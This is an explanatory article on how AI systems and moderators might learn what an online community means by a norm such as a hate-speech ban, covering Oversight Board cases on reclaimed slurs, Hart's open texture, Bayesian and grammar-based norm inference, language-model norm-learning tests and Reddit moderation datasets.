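# Learning what a community means by a norm, such as a ban on hate speech, from its members' conduct and feedback

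## Why members of one community understand a hate-speech rule differently

An online community's norms are its standards for what members must, may or must not do, such as a ban on hate speech. Members can agree on the wording of such a ban and still disagree about which posts break it. Researchers in artificial intelligence and online moderation have therefore built systems that try to learn from what members do and the corrections they offer which posts a particular community considers violations.

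### One video and its readers

In 2025 an Instagram user filmed a video while walking along a street in Berlin and talking in Turkish. The user said that a Turkish-speaking "f*****" was probably a shock to the Turks of Berlin, and that this was a good reason to speak a lot of Turkish on camera. The Turkish word, like the English one, is a slur for gay men, and the user was applying it to themselves. Meta, which owns Instagram, removed the video under its policy on hateful conduct. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and argued that the speaker belonged to the marginalised group and that the video contained "a reclaimed word". Members of a stigmatised group reclaim a term when they take one that others have used against them and make it a sign of pride or solidarity. After the Board raised the case, Meta restored the video and four other posts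 removed for similar reasons, according to the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026).

Under its written rule, Meta removes content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs", but allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, if their intent is clear. Three people could apply this rule to the Berlin video in good faith and reach different conclusions.

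A newcomer who knows only the prohibition will probably see the word and conclude that the video breaks the rule. Even after reading the exception, the newcomer can't apply it without knowing that the speaker belongs to the group, that the tone is playful, and that some people in this circle talk about themselves this way.

A gay Turkish speaker may know all of that and hear a joke. They may understand the ban as protecting people like the speaker from attack, and nobody in the video is attacking anyone. Another gay Turkish speaker may have heard the word mostly from people who meant harm, and may want it removed no matter who says it. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found low agreement about reclaimed slurs even among people who belonged to the targeted groups.

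Before people can decide whether an action breaks a hate-speech rule, they have to decide how much of what they see is part of the action. Moderators often have very little to go on besides the policy. In January 2025, a user posted a political poem on Instagram as eight images, one of which contained two slurs. Meta's software sent only that image to a moderator, who could not see the other seven and removed it. The poem criticised Argentina's government and public indifference to its effects on vulnerable groups, so the slurs fell under the policy's exceptions, but the Oversight Board judged in *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* that it was virtually impossible for the reviewer to work that out from one image. Meta also removed an image containing no slur from a Brazilian post honouring older lesbian couples, while the reclaimed word appeared in two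 other images of the same post, according to the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*.

Even moderators who share a language and look at the same post can disagree. In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words used against men seen as effeminate, with a caption explaining that the aim was to reclaim them. One user reported the post for nudity, and a moderator left it up. Another user reported it for sexual solicitation, and a second moderator removed it as hate speech. A third restored it on appeal, a fourth removed it again after another report, and a fifth upheld that removal. All five spoke fluent Arabic. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) called the removal a clear error. The first moderator was reviewing a complaint about nudity, so that decision may reveal little about the hate-speech rule, but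 of the other four, three decided against the post and one decided for it. Nobody could establish why they disagreed, because Meta did not require moderators to record their reasons.

### Norms, rules and the people who apply them

A prohibition is a norm that forbids something, and a violation is an action that breaks a norm. A sanction is a penalty for a violation, such as a rebuke, content removal or a ban. A community's normative system consists of its norms and the people or software that detect and respond to violations. On Instagram, this includes Meta's policy staff, automated detectors, moderators and the users who report posts.

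Many online communities are also open systems, where participants may enter and leave freely and nobody knows in advance what they want or what they mean by their words. Wikipedia is an example, since anyone with internet access can edit it. *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2021) attributes Wikipedia editors' differing views about how to edit partly to this openness.

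A norm is distinct from the sentence that states it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives the example of a request made by email, which is not the same thing as the string of signs in the message. The philosopher G. H. von Wright likewise distinguished norms from their formulations. Some norms have no official wording. When Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) studied Reddit, a site made up of many separately moderated forums, in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, about half of the forums had no explicit rules. Members learned the norms from the posts they saw, from votes and replies, and from dealing with moderators.

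The meaning of a norm is the line a community draws in practice between actions that break the norm and actions that do not. Two communities with the same written rule can draw this line in different places, and a community's line can move over the years even if the rule's wording stays the same.

Social scientists call a norm descriptive when it concerns how people behave, and injunctive when it concerns how they think people ought to behave. In a gaming forum, for example, most regulars might trade slurs as banter while a majority of members privately wish that everyone would stop. A newcomer who copies the regulars has learned the descriptive norm correctly but may still be doing something most members disapprove of. A ban on hate speech is an injunctive norm, so a count of how often people use a word cannot by itself establish whether the community permits it.

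The word "community" fits Instagram poorly. Meta wrote the rule without its users, and a small group such as queer Turkish speakers in Berlin may differ from the platform on what counts as hate speech among themselves. Anyone who builds a system to learn the norm therefore has to choose whose norm it should learn.

### Open texture

Better drafting might have prevented only some of the trouble over the Berlin video. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) gave the classic reasons for thinking that drafting has such limits in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He began with two fathers on their way to church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat at the door and says that this is the right way to behave. His son must guess which details of the example matter, such as whether to use his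 left hand, move slowly, or put the hat under the seat. The boy who was told the rule seems not to face such questions.

Someone following a rule can be sure what it requires only in plain cases, the familiar ones in which people already agree about how the words apply. If a park bans vehicles, a car may not enter. Bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share some features with a car and lack others, so it is unclear whether the word "vehicle" covers them. Further rules of interpretation cannot remove all the doubt, since they also consist of general words that need interpreting. Hart argued that in these unclear cases a rule guides people much as an example does. Whoever has to decide must ask whether the new case resembles a plain case closely enough in the respects that matter. Hart called this feature of rules open texture, a term that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had introduced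 in writing about empirical statements.

Hart attributed the problem to limited foresight as well as to language. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully settled what they want. Whoever banned vehicles from the park chose quiet over cars, but never considered a child's electric toy car. When the toy car turns up, someone has to weigh the competing interests, and the decision makes the aim of the rule more definite. Doubt can remain even when rule-makers foresee a kind of case. Meta's drafters anticipated cases like the Berlin video when they wrote the exception for reclaimed slurs, but the words "empowering" and "clear" still left room for doubt.

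What Hart called formalism avoids such choices. It treats certain features of the plain case as necessary and sufficient, and applies them regardless of what else is present. This makes decisions predictable, but it settles future cases "in the dark". For example, removing every post that contains a word from a fixed list would treat the Berlin video exactly like an insult shouted at a stranger.

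Open texture causes more trouble in some areas than in others. Hart observed that a rule against killing works well because few circumstances change people's view of a killing, and those few, such as self-defence, are fairly easy to state. The duty to take reasonable care has to fit circumstances too varied to list, so courts develop it case by case. A ban on hate speech looks closer to the duty of reasonable care, because the speaker, the target, the tone and the setting can each change whether the same sentence counts as hate speech.

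*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains the disagreement between Hart and Lon Fuller in their 1958 exchange in the *Harvard Law Review*. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertainty. Fuller insisted that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself, even in the cases Hart thought were plain. The Berlin video lends Fuller some support, because the word in it is about as plain a slur as one could find, yet Meta eventually decided that its use broke no rule. A follower of Hart can reply that the exception was part of the written rule all along, but both accounts imply that recognising the word was not enough to decide the case.

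People who agree about vocabulary can also disagree about a rule because they weigh its purposes differently. In *Garner v Burr*, an English case reported in 1951, Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down a road behind his tractor. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act, which aimed among other things to protect road surfaces. Everyone involved was competent in English, and on the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on law and language, the courts disagreed about how to balance that purpose against the principle that criminal law should give people clear warning. A moderator and a user may disagree about a slur for similar reasons, if one cares most about keeping the word out of public view and the other about not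 punishing people who haven't attacked anyone.

### Why "hate speech" resists a fixed definition

People disagree about even the core meaning of "hate speech", whereas most accept a core meaning for "vehicle". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* organises the debate using four possible bases for a definition, distinguished by the legal scholar Robert Post: the harm that speech causes, the ideas it conveys, the kinds of words it contains, and its connection to human dignity.

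These bases lead to different verdicts on the same posts. Under a definition by words, the Berlin video is hate speech, but "Arabs out of France", an example from the encyclopedia that contains no slur, is not. A definition by ideas would plausibly reverse both verdicts. If the test is dignity, speech counts when it undermines its targets' standing as social equals, and it is hard to see how the Berlin user's joke does that. If the test is harm, the verdict depends largely on who watches the video and what follows. Post advised judging a definition by whether it achieves what its users want from it. Two members with different aims can therefore hold different definitions without either misunderstanding the term.

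Brown (2017), in *What Is Hate Speech?*, argues that joining all these elements with "or" would not complete the definition, because whenever a list seems complete, people meet something else that they want to call hate speech. He concludes that the term has several meanings that overlap like the resemblances among members of a family, with no single feature common to all. If he is right, the search for one correct definition will fail. A community needs only a line that its own members can recognise, though finding one is still hard.

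The rule is difficult to apply partly because the verdict can depend on people rather than on text. The exception for self-reference depends on who is speaking, which a reader often cannot verify. The verdict can also depend on where a word is used. One of the five posts that Meta restored was a comment from Ecuador in which a user greeted a friend with a word that people have used against indigenous and mestizo people of lower social standing. Meta accepted that Ecuadorians often use the word with affection.

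Audiences differ too. The philosopher Renée Bolinger distinguishes three things that people may mean when they call a slur offensive. They may mean that the audience took offence, that the utterance warranted offence, or that it was rational for the audience to take offence whether or not the utterance warranted it. The third sense covers cases such as a speaker who is new to the language and uses a slur in ignorance. It might also cover a stranger who comes across the Berlin video without knowing who is talking. Organisations that spoke to the Oversight Board about the Arabic post similarly warned that some audiences may go on hearing a slur whatever the speaker intends, so it is difficult to declare a word reclaimed for everyone.

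What people consider hate speech also changes over time. Chance and colleagues recall that casual homophobia in American entertainment in the early 2000s made the f-slur seem acceptable in everyday speech, and that advocacy in the mid-2010s led the public to reconsider. The term "hate speech" has also broadened. According to Brown, the legal scholar Mari Matsuda coined it to mean, at its core, racist insult, and people now apply it to much that is neither racist nor an insult. Within a single community, views can also change as the membership does. Freitas dos Santos (2024), in *A Multi-Scenario Approach to Continuously Learn and Understand the Evolution*, imagines a community whose view of the N-word shifts as more African Americans join and greet one another with it.

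The actions that count as violations can change over time, which machine learning researchers call concept drift. Hart and Brown both give reason to use the label with some care. When a community removes a kind of post that it has never removed before, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the community has changed its view or has met that kind of post for the first time and settled a question that had always been open.

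### Learning the line from cases

If no definition can settle in advance what violates a norm, a system has to keep learning it, and Freitas dos Santos and his co-authors describe a loop for doing so. The system observes actions, such as posts or edits, and infers the meaning of the norm, that is, which of those actions the community treats as violations. It explains the result, for instance by showing the author of a blocked post which words counted against it. Members can then object that a blocked action was harmless or that an accepted one was a violation. The system uses this feedback to revise what it has learned, and the revised version is tested on the next actions. The 2021 paper left the revision step for future work, and the 2024 thesis implemented it, testing it mainly on Wikipedia edits.

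Such a loop can draw on three kinds of evidence. One is conduct and the sanctions that follow it. An observable reaction, such as a rebuke or a removal, is a sanctioning signal. It suggests that someone saw a violation but does not prove that there was one. Before the appeal, Meta's records listed the Berlin video as a violation, so a system that learned from them then would have learned a mistake.

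Acceptance signals, such as upvotes or a post staying up, are indirect evidence that a community tolerates an action. The Arabic post drew roughly 9,000 views and 2,000 reactions but only three reports. That looks like tolerance but doesn't prove it, because a reaction can express anger, and people who scrolled past without responding may have disliked the post, missed its point or not cared.

Feedback is a member's explicit judgement that an action did or did not violate the norm. The Berlin user's appeal and the reports against the Arabic post were both feedback. Feedback is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, but the people who give it often have a stake in the outcome. The owner of the Arabic account told the Oversight Board that homophobic trolls had been reporting its posts en masse.

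## Inferring a prohibition from conduct and sanctions

Researchers first studied how to infer norms in simulated societies of software agents, which are programs that act on their own in a shared environment. A simulated park differs greatly from an argument about a slur, but its designer writes the norms and can therefore measure how accurately a new agent infers them.

A newcomer to an open system cannot depend on asking what the norms are or on having the society announce them. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, point out that norms may be implicit or changing, that agents may lack a common vocabulary, and that some agents may be malicious. The newcomer then has to infer the norms from how others behave and how they react to one another.

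### Learning from what draws a rebuke

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, designed an agent that starts from other agents' reactions. It enters a park where other agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few of them dislike littering and yell or shake their heads at anyone who does it. The newcomer doesn't know what the yelling is about, but it is built to recognize yelling as disapproval. The rest of the method depends on that ability.

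The newcomer keeps a log of who did what and when. In one example, agent A eats at time 1, litters at time 2 and moves at time 3, and agent B sanctions A at time 4. When a sanction appears in the log, the newcomer extracts the events that led up to it, here the last three, and stores them with the sanction as an episode: eat, litter, move, sanction.

The agent then looks for patterns in the episodes using association-rule mining, which finds things that tend to occur together, such as products that shoppers buy on the same trip. It keeps the events whose share of episodes reaches a threshold, combines them into ordered pairs, tests the pairs against the same threshold, and repeats the process with longer sequences. Savarimuthu and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm so that a sequence could repeat an event, because a society might tolerate one dropped wrapper and punish the second.

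In the paper's example, the agent has stored ten episodes. All ten contain eating and littering, and four contain moving. If the agent keeps only what occurs in at least 50% of episodes, it discards moving. Eating followed directly by littering occurs in all ten episodes and littering followed by eating in five, but eating twice in a row occurs in only one and littering twice in a row in none. No sequence of three reaches the threshold. This leaves four candidate norms: bans on eating, on littering, and on each of the two remaining sequences. A threshold of 100% would remove only the ban on littering followed by eating.

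Even at the strictest threshold, the algorithm wrongly infers that eating is prohibited, because in every one of these episodes an agent eats and then litters immediately afterwards. More episodes of the same kind would not correct the error. The algorithm measures how often eating comes before a sanction and ignores how often eating goes unsanctioned. Because the agent creates an episode only when a sanction occurs, seeing others eat without being sanctioned would not remove the supposed ban, however often it happened.

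The agent asks another agent nearby whether a candidate norm holds. If the answer is yes, it records the candidate as an identified norm. Otherwise it tries the next candidate or gathers more data. Savarimuthu and colleagues have the agent infer candidates before asking because a society may have a very long list of norms, most of them irrelevant to what the newcomer is doing, and because a stranger may lie. A shortlist limits how far a liar can mislead the newcomer, although a liar can still confirm a false candidate.

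Norms also lapse, so the agent repeats the inference at intervals and deletes a norm once it stops finding sanctions that support it. However, sanctions can disappear either because the punishers have left or because everyone has started to obey. An agent that deletes a norm everyone else obeys will probably break it, be sanctioned, and have to learn it again.

In the first park simulation, 50 agents never littered, 46 littered, and four didn't litter and punished those who did. All the agents identified the norm within 91 rounds when they could check candidate norms only with punishers, and within seven when they could ask anyone who already knew it. A second simulation spread 50 agents over four societies, with four punishers who moved between them. Two punishers punished littering in a quarter of the cases where they could, and the other two punished eating in 5%. In one society the last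 punisher left at about round 463, and by round 560 no agent there held either norm. When an agent that punished eating arrived at round 944, others again began to infer a ban on eating.

The simulations show that agents can pick up and drop norms in this way, but they use a minimal definition of a society's norm. The punishers acted on personal dislikes, and four agents in a hundred were enough to establish a ban for everyone. The simulation did not account for whether the other 96 wanted one. The method also needs visible and prompt sanctions, so it would miss a speeding ticket that arrives two days later or a quiet loss of reputation.

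### Learning from what agents avoid

If nobody litters, nobody gets yelled at for littering, so an agent that learns from sanctions can't learn that littering is prohibited. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, first presented at a workshop in 2013, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) instead assume that everyone complies, and they look for things that agents could have done but didn't.

To know what an agent could have done, the newcomer needs a plan library, which is a set of ways agents can achieve their goals. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that everyone shares the same library. In a society that forbids travellers to pass through London, for example, the newcomer watches someone travel from Aberdeen to Paris by another route, infers the traveller's goal from the steps, and generates the other plans that would have achieved it. Some of those go through London, so passing through London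 becomes a possible prohibition. The newcomer permanently removes from the list of possible prohibitions anything a traveller actually does. For obligations, the newcomer instead starts with every conceivable obligation on the list and removes those that some traveller with the relevant goal failed to meet.

A single violation can make the basic algorithm miss a norm. Once one traveller has changed planes in London, the algorithm permanently rules out the possibility that London is off limits. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore added a version that counts the journeys that fit each possible norm and those that contradict it, and keeps the norm if the ratio is high enough.

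Counting doesn't help when agents avoid something for reasons unrelated to norms. A route may be slow or expensive, which the algorithm doesn't consider. A place may also be unreachable. If norms close the only two roads to a village, no compliant agent visits it, and the algorithm will conclude that the village is forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi consider this mistake harmless, since a compliant newcomer couldn't reach the village either. Their evidence for the approach was slight. In an unpublished trial on a simulated road network, a simpler version of the algorithm found the prohibitions and obligations when every agent complied, but inferred many false obligations when it had seen only a few journeys.

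A ban on hate speech would be harder still to learn this way. Suppose nobody on a gardening forum has ever typed a particular slur. The members may forbid the word, or they may never have had occasion to use it. To tell which, the newcomer would need a list of the ways members might have said what they wanted to say, and nobody has such a plan library for conversation. The review *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists how to detect prohibitions without enforcement among its research questions.

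### Weighing both kinds of evidence

Cranefield and colleagues, including Savarimuthu, Oren and Meneguzzi, combined the two approaches. Their agents travel through a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Each node stands for a state of affairs, and each link stands for an action that leads from one state to another. The newcomer considers every norm it can write in one of six forms, where *n* and *c* stand for nodes.

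| When the norm applies | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Visit *n* at some point | Never visit *n* |
| Immediately after *c* | Go to *n* next | Do not go to *n* next |
| Any time after *c* | Visit *n* at some later point | Never visit *n* afterwards |

For each candidate, the newcomer keeps the odds that this norm holds as against the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. Ordinary Bayesian probabilities would require a complete list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true, and norms aren't like that, because several can hold at once. With odds, the newcomer only has to compare two hypotheses at a time:

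new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the norm holds ÷ probability of the observation if there are no norms)

Each observation consists of a path through the graph and a record of the steps at which someone sanctioned the traveller. The newcomer updates the odds once for the sanctions and once for the path.

The update for sanctions uses three probabilities: *o*, that someone observes a violation; *s*, that an observer then sanctions it; and *p*, that a traveller is punished at any given step for reasons unrelated to a norm, such as malice. Suppose *o* is 0.5, *s* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.01. The likelihoods for a single step are then as follows.

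| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The step breaks the candidate norm | *p* + (1 − *p*) × *o* × *s* = 0.208 | (1 − *p*) × (1 − *o* × *s*) = 0.792 |
| The step doesn't break it, or there is no norm | *p* = 0.01 | 1 − *p* = 0.99 |

If the newcomer sees an agent litter and get yelled at, the odds of a ban on littering are multiplied by 0.208 ÷ 0.01, or about 21. If nobody reacts, the odds are multiplied by 0.792 ÷ 0.99, or 0.8. This drop is small because four out of five violations go unsanctioned even if the ban exists. It takes fourteen unsanctioned instances to cancel one sanctioned instance.

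Suppose the newcomer watches ten agents eat and then litter, and sees two of them yelled at as they drop their rubbish. Starting from odds of 0.5, the value that Cranefield and colleagues used, the odds of a ban on littering rise to about 36 to 1. The odds of a ban on eating fall to about 1 to 19, because nobody objected while the agents ate. The mining algorithm could not tell which of the two actions was banned without asking someone. This inference depends on sanctions coming immediately after the violation. If people in the park hesitated before yelling, the newcomer would link the yelling to the wrong action.

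The result is also sensitive to the rate of stray punishment. If *p* were 0.1 instead of 0.01, one sanctioned instance would multiply the odds by only 2.8. The formula also assumes that stray punishment is equally likely after any step, but malicious users online often target particular content. The trolls who mass-reported the queer Arabic account targeted one kind of post. A newcomer using this formula would see repeated sanctions on such posts and become confident that the community forbids them.

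The update for the path makes it possible to learn from what travellers avoid. Cranefield and colleagues assume that a traveller first decides whether to comply. Compliant travellers pick at random among the plans that break no norm, and the others pick at random among all the plans. Take a graph with four nodes in which anyone going from *a* to *d* must pass through either *b* or *c*, and suppose that travellers decide to comply 99% of the time. If a norm forbids going to *b* after *a*, the probability that a traveller goes through *c* is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.995. Without norms it is 0.5. Each journey through *c* therefore nearly doubles the odds of the prohibition, and each journey through *b* divides them by 100. Seven journeys through *c* are enough to outweigh one through *b*, whereas a single violation ruled the norm out in Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm.

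### Different norms, identical behaviour

Cranefield and colleagues use a graph like this one to show that more data cannot always distinguish two norms. In that graph, a norm that forbids going to *b* after *a* allows the same journeys as a norm that requires going to *c* after *a*. A journey that violates one violates the other at the same step, so the two norms also predict the same sanctions. Every observation therefore multiplies the odds of both norms by the same number, and a newcomer who began with no preference between them will never acquire one.

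An observer can use sanctions to tell apart some norms that allow the same journeys. An obligation to visit *c* at some point also rules out the route through *b*, but a traveller breaks it only by reaching *d* without having visited *c*. A rebuke on arrival at *b* would therefore suggest the prohibition, and a rebuke on arrival at *d* would suggest the obligation. Where sanctions don't help, the environment has to change before the observer can tell the norms apart. If a third route opened from *a* to *d*, a traveller who took it would comply with "do not go to *b* next" but violate "go to *c* next".

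The rules "never use this word" and "never attack a member" can also fit the same history equally well. Suppose that people on a forum have used a certain slur only when attacking members, that every attack so far has included it, and that moderators have removed all these posts. A system that had learned either rule would have made no mistakes. Then a gay member greets a friend with the word, and a stranger tells the same member, in polite language, that people like him should not exist. The ban on the word would block the greeting and allow the attack, while the ban on attacks would do the reverse.

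The forum's problem is less hopeless than the graph's, because posts that distinguish the possible rules could still appear. Until they do, thousands more posts of the familiar kind will not help, and a newcomer can prefer one rule to another only because of what it already believed. Like Hart's boy at the church door, it has to guess which details matter. If nobody has ever used the word affectionately on the forum, even the members may not have decided whether they would mind.

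### Tests on a travel network

Because different norms can have the same effect, Cranefield and colleagues scored their newcomer on its behaviour rather than on whether it had identified the right norms. The newcomer generated journeys that followed its inferred norms, and precision was the share of these that complied with the real norms. Recall was the share of all truly compliant journeys that it was willing to make. A newcomer that wrongly believes in many prohibitions has low recall, because it refuses journeys that the real norms allow.

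The network had 35 nodes, and seven of the 1,932 candidate norms were real. In the comparison with the older methods, the newcomer was cautious and in nearly every run adopted the 18 candidates with the highest odds, so at least 11 of those it adopted were not real norms. The table gives average precision and recall, in per cent, after 20 observed journeys.

| Travellers who ignored the norms | Bayesian odds | Data mining | Plan recognition |
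|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 and 96 | 45 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| 30% | 67 and 85 | 5 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 60% | 62 and 81 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 100% | 57 and 74 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The Bayesian newcomer coped even when no traveller was trying to comply, presumably because sanctions still showed which steps were violations. In a separate test with 30% of travellers ignoring the norms, sanctions raised its precision and somewhat lowered its recall. Cranefield and colleagues say the older methods collapsed because they inferred too many norms, which ruled out every permissible journey. That explanation fits plan recognition, which returned between 25 and 27 norms, better than data mining, which returned between 8 and 17, fewer than the Bayesian newcomer adopted. Data mining may instead have picked more restrictive norms. Cranefield and colleagues also acknowledge that writing the real norms in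 their own method's language may have disadvantaged the others.

The conditions also favored learning. Someone observed 99% of violations and sanctioned 99% of those observed, so one sanctioned step multiplied the odds that a norm existed by about 98, and one unsanctioned violation divided them by about 50. Few online communities are policed that closely, and even under these conditions about a third of the newcomer's journeys broke a real norm.

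### Searching a grammar of norms

The Bayesian newcomer had only 1,932 candidates to consider because the six forms and the network allowed no more. Norms with exceptions and chains of conditions have no such limit. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) replaced the list with a grammar, a set of rules that can build infinitely many norms out of smaller parts. Each rule has a probability, so some norms are more likely than others before any evidence is considered. "No norm" starts with a probability of one half, short conditions are more likely than long ones, and "any colour" is more likely than a particular colour.

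The newcomer explores the grammar by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a kind of guided random walk. It starts with a randomly generated norm and replaces a randomly chosen part with a newly generated one. It then compares the old and new norms by how well each explains the observed behaviour and how probable each is under the grammar. The newcomer moves to the new norm if the comparison favours it, and sometimes when it doesn't, which helps it avoid getting stuck. Cranefield and Dhiman also made the walk less likely to settle on norms that explained the behaviour no better than "no norm".

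They tested this with a simulated robot arm that cleared blocks from a table with three zones. After a red block had gone into zone 1, the next block had to go into zone 2, except that square blocks were always allowed in zone 3. When at most about a quarter of the robot's runs ignored the norm, the search found that this norm or an equivalent one was the most probable explanation. When more runs ignored it, "no norm" was sometimes a better explanation of what the newcomer had seen. If the newcomer adopted the norm that the walk visited most often, its precision ranged from 77% to 98% and its recall from 88% to 98%, even when over half of the runs ignored the norm.

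Walks from different starting points should converge if they run for long enough, but these did not. A standard measure of the disagreement between them, which should fall towards 1, rose from 1.05 to 1.24. So although the search was good at finding a plausible norm, the time it spent on each norm is a poor guide to that norm's probability. On the older travel task, the search did about as well as the 2016 method when nearly everyone complied and slightly worse when 30% of travellers ignored the norms.

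The grammar also helps the newcomer choose between norms that fit the evidence equally well. If the only green block on the table is square, a ban on putting green squares in zone 1 has the same effect as a ban on putting anything green there, and the grammar favours the broader ban. That is reasonable for blocks. But until someone on the imaginary forum used the banned word about themselves, a similar preference for short, general rules would favour "never use this word" over a ban with an exception for such uses, and the simpler rule would have removed the Berlin video.

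In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) likewise have newcomers update their belief in each candidate norm by Bayes' rule.

### Language models as newcomers

Language models don't need a list of candidate norms or a grammar, since they can state a guess in ordinary words. They have also been trained on text about many human norms, so researchers testing whether they can infer a norm have to invent ones the models could not already know. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, wrote 50 such norms, including which door to leave by and what shape a queue should take. A model spent 200 steps in a simulated place such as a café, where a red cross marked anyone who had just broken the norm. It then had to complete new tasks there without any violations.

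Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of the tests, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 44.0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7%, so most of its difficulty was in working out the norm. The models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a sanction, but kept the guess until it received a red cross itself. A learner that knew every violation drew a cross could have ruled the guess out after one of those moves.

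Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found that language models also confuse habits with norms. They had a newcomer model join a group of models that discussed exam questions and shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol in every message. Individual members also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using a favourite made-up word. The newcomer copied the habits along with the norm. Showing it which of its messages the group had rejected reduced the copying but did not stop it. When Wynn and colleagues capped the length of the newcomer's messages and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, in most set-ups the newcomer became worse at both answering the questions and following the norm.

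Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave all the other agents in the café an irrelevant habit. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms tested. The models and tasks differed, so the two findings don't strictly conflict, but the difference in sanctions may explain part of the gap. In the café, a red cross appeared at the step that broke the norm. In the discussion group, a newcomer that broke the norm got only the words "No response", which didn't show which part of its message was at fault. A forum member whose post disappears without explanation is in much the same position.

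## Reading a norm from what a community keeps and removes

Few online communities mark each violation as clearly as the simulated café did with its red crosses. An outsider can usually see only which posts disappeared, which stayed up, and how members voted. Researchers have tried to infer norms from all three, mostly on Reddit, where votes are public and a removed comment leaves a visible gap.

### What moderators remove

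Chandrasekharan and colleagues built the record of removals that much later work relies on. From May 2016 to March 2017 they saved Reddit comments as people posted them, then checked 24 hours later whether a moderator had removed each one. They discarded about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often delete everything under an offending comment and the replies may not have broken any rule. After further filtering they had 2.8 million removed comments from 100 Reddit forums, called subreddits.

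For each subreddit, the researchers trained a classifier to tell removed comments from surviving ones, using equal numbers of each. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed it. When at least 96 classifiers predicted removal, they took the comment as evidence of a norm shared across Reddit. To find local norms, they looked for comments that only one subreddit's classifier, or one group of similar classifiers, would remove. Three people read samples of these comments and named the norm that each sample seemed to break. They identified eight norms shared by most of the subreddits, 21 shared within groups of subreddits, and 15 specific to single subreddits.

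Racist and homophobic hate speech was among the eight shared violations. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appeared as a violation in only one group of subreddits (r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool). The example of shared hate speech contained a racial slur, while the example of hostility used everyday words to compare immigrants to rubbish. Moderators may therefore agree much more widely about a ban defined by words than about one defined by ideas.

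But the difference may lie partly in the classifiers. They relied on words and short phrases, and their average F1 score was 71%. (F1 is high only when a classifier catches most violations and raises few false alarms.) Such classifiers detect slurs far more easily than contempt expressed in ordinary words, so other subreddits may have removed contemptuous comments without their classifiers learning to do so.

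A newcomer would struggle to guess some of the local norms. Moderators in several subreddits removed comments that only said thank you, perhaps because they cluttered the discussion, and r/askscience did not tolerate high-school-level theories. The three readers could not tell what norm the comments had broken in 32 of the 100 samples. The data contained neither the surrounding conversation nor the moderators' reasons. The classifiers also could not learn a norm that nobody had broken, as with the slur that nobody had typed on the gardening forum.

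Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) studied these removals again in *Decoding the Rule Book*, using a model that can score a phrase by itself. During training the model splits each comment into two pieces, scores them separately, and adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. In r/politics the word "Russian" scored 0.96 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.56 across subreddits, because users there accused one another of being Russian spies. In r/Games some company names scored high, and many of the removed comments containing them criticised the company.

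These scores show where subreddits differ, but the phrases are only clues to the norms. Kim and colleagues warn that moderators do not remove every comment containing a high-scoring phrase, and that a classifier may have learned a coincidental pattern. A classifier that treated "Russian" as forbidden would repeat the error of banning a word when the community objects to attacks.

### What the surrounding conversation adds

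Moderators sometimes explain a removal by replying to the comment and citing a rule. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, searched for such replies in Reddit's 100,000 most popular subreddits. They kept replies that gave a rule's number or exact text, and recovered each removed comment and the conversation before it. The resulting dataset, NormVio, contains about 20,000 removed comments and 32,000 that moderators left up under the same posts. Incivility and hate speech together accounted for only 55% of the removals, and hate speech alone for a small minority. The dataset leaves out unwritten norms, because it includes a removed comment only if a moderator cited a rule.

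Park and colleagues sorted the rules into nine types and trained classifiers to detect violations of each. Some classifiers used only the comment, while others also used the subreddit's name, the earlier conversation, or both. The best model reached an average F1 of 78.6%, about 1.5 times the score of methods that ignored context. The subreddit's name helped detect every type of violation. The earlier conversation had mixed effects and helped little with incivility and harassment, although a person would want to read it to decide whether an insult was a joke between friends.

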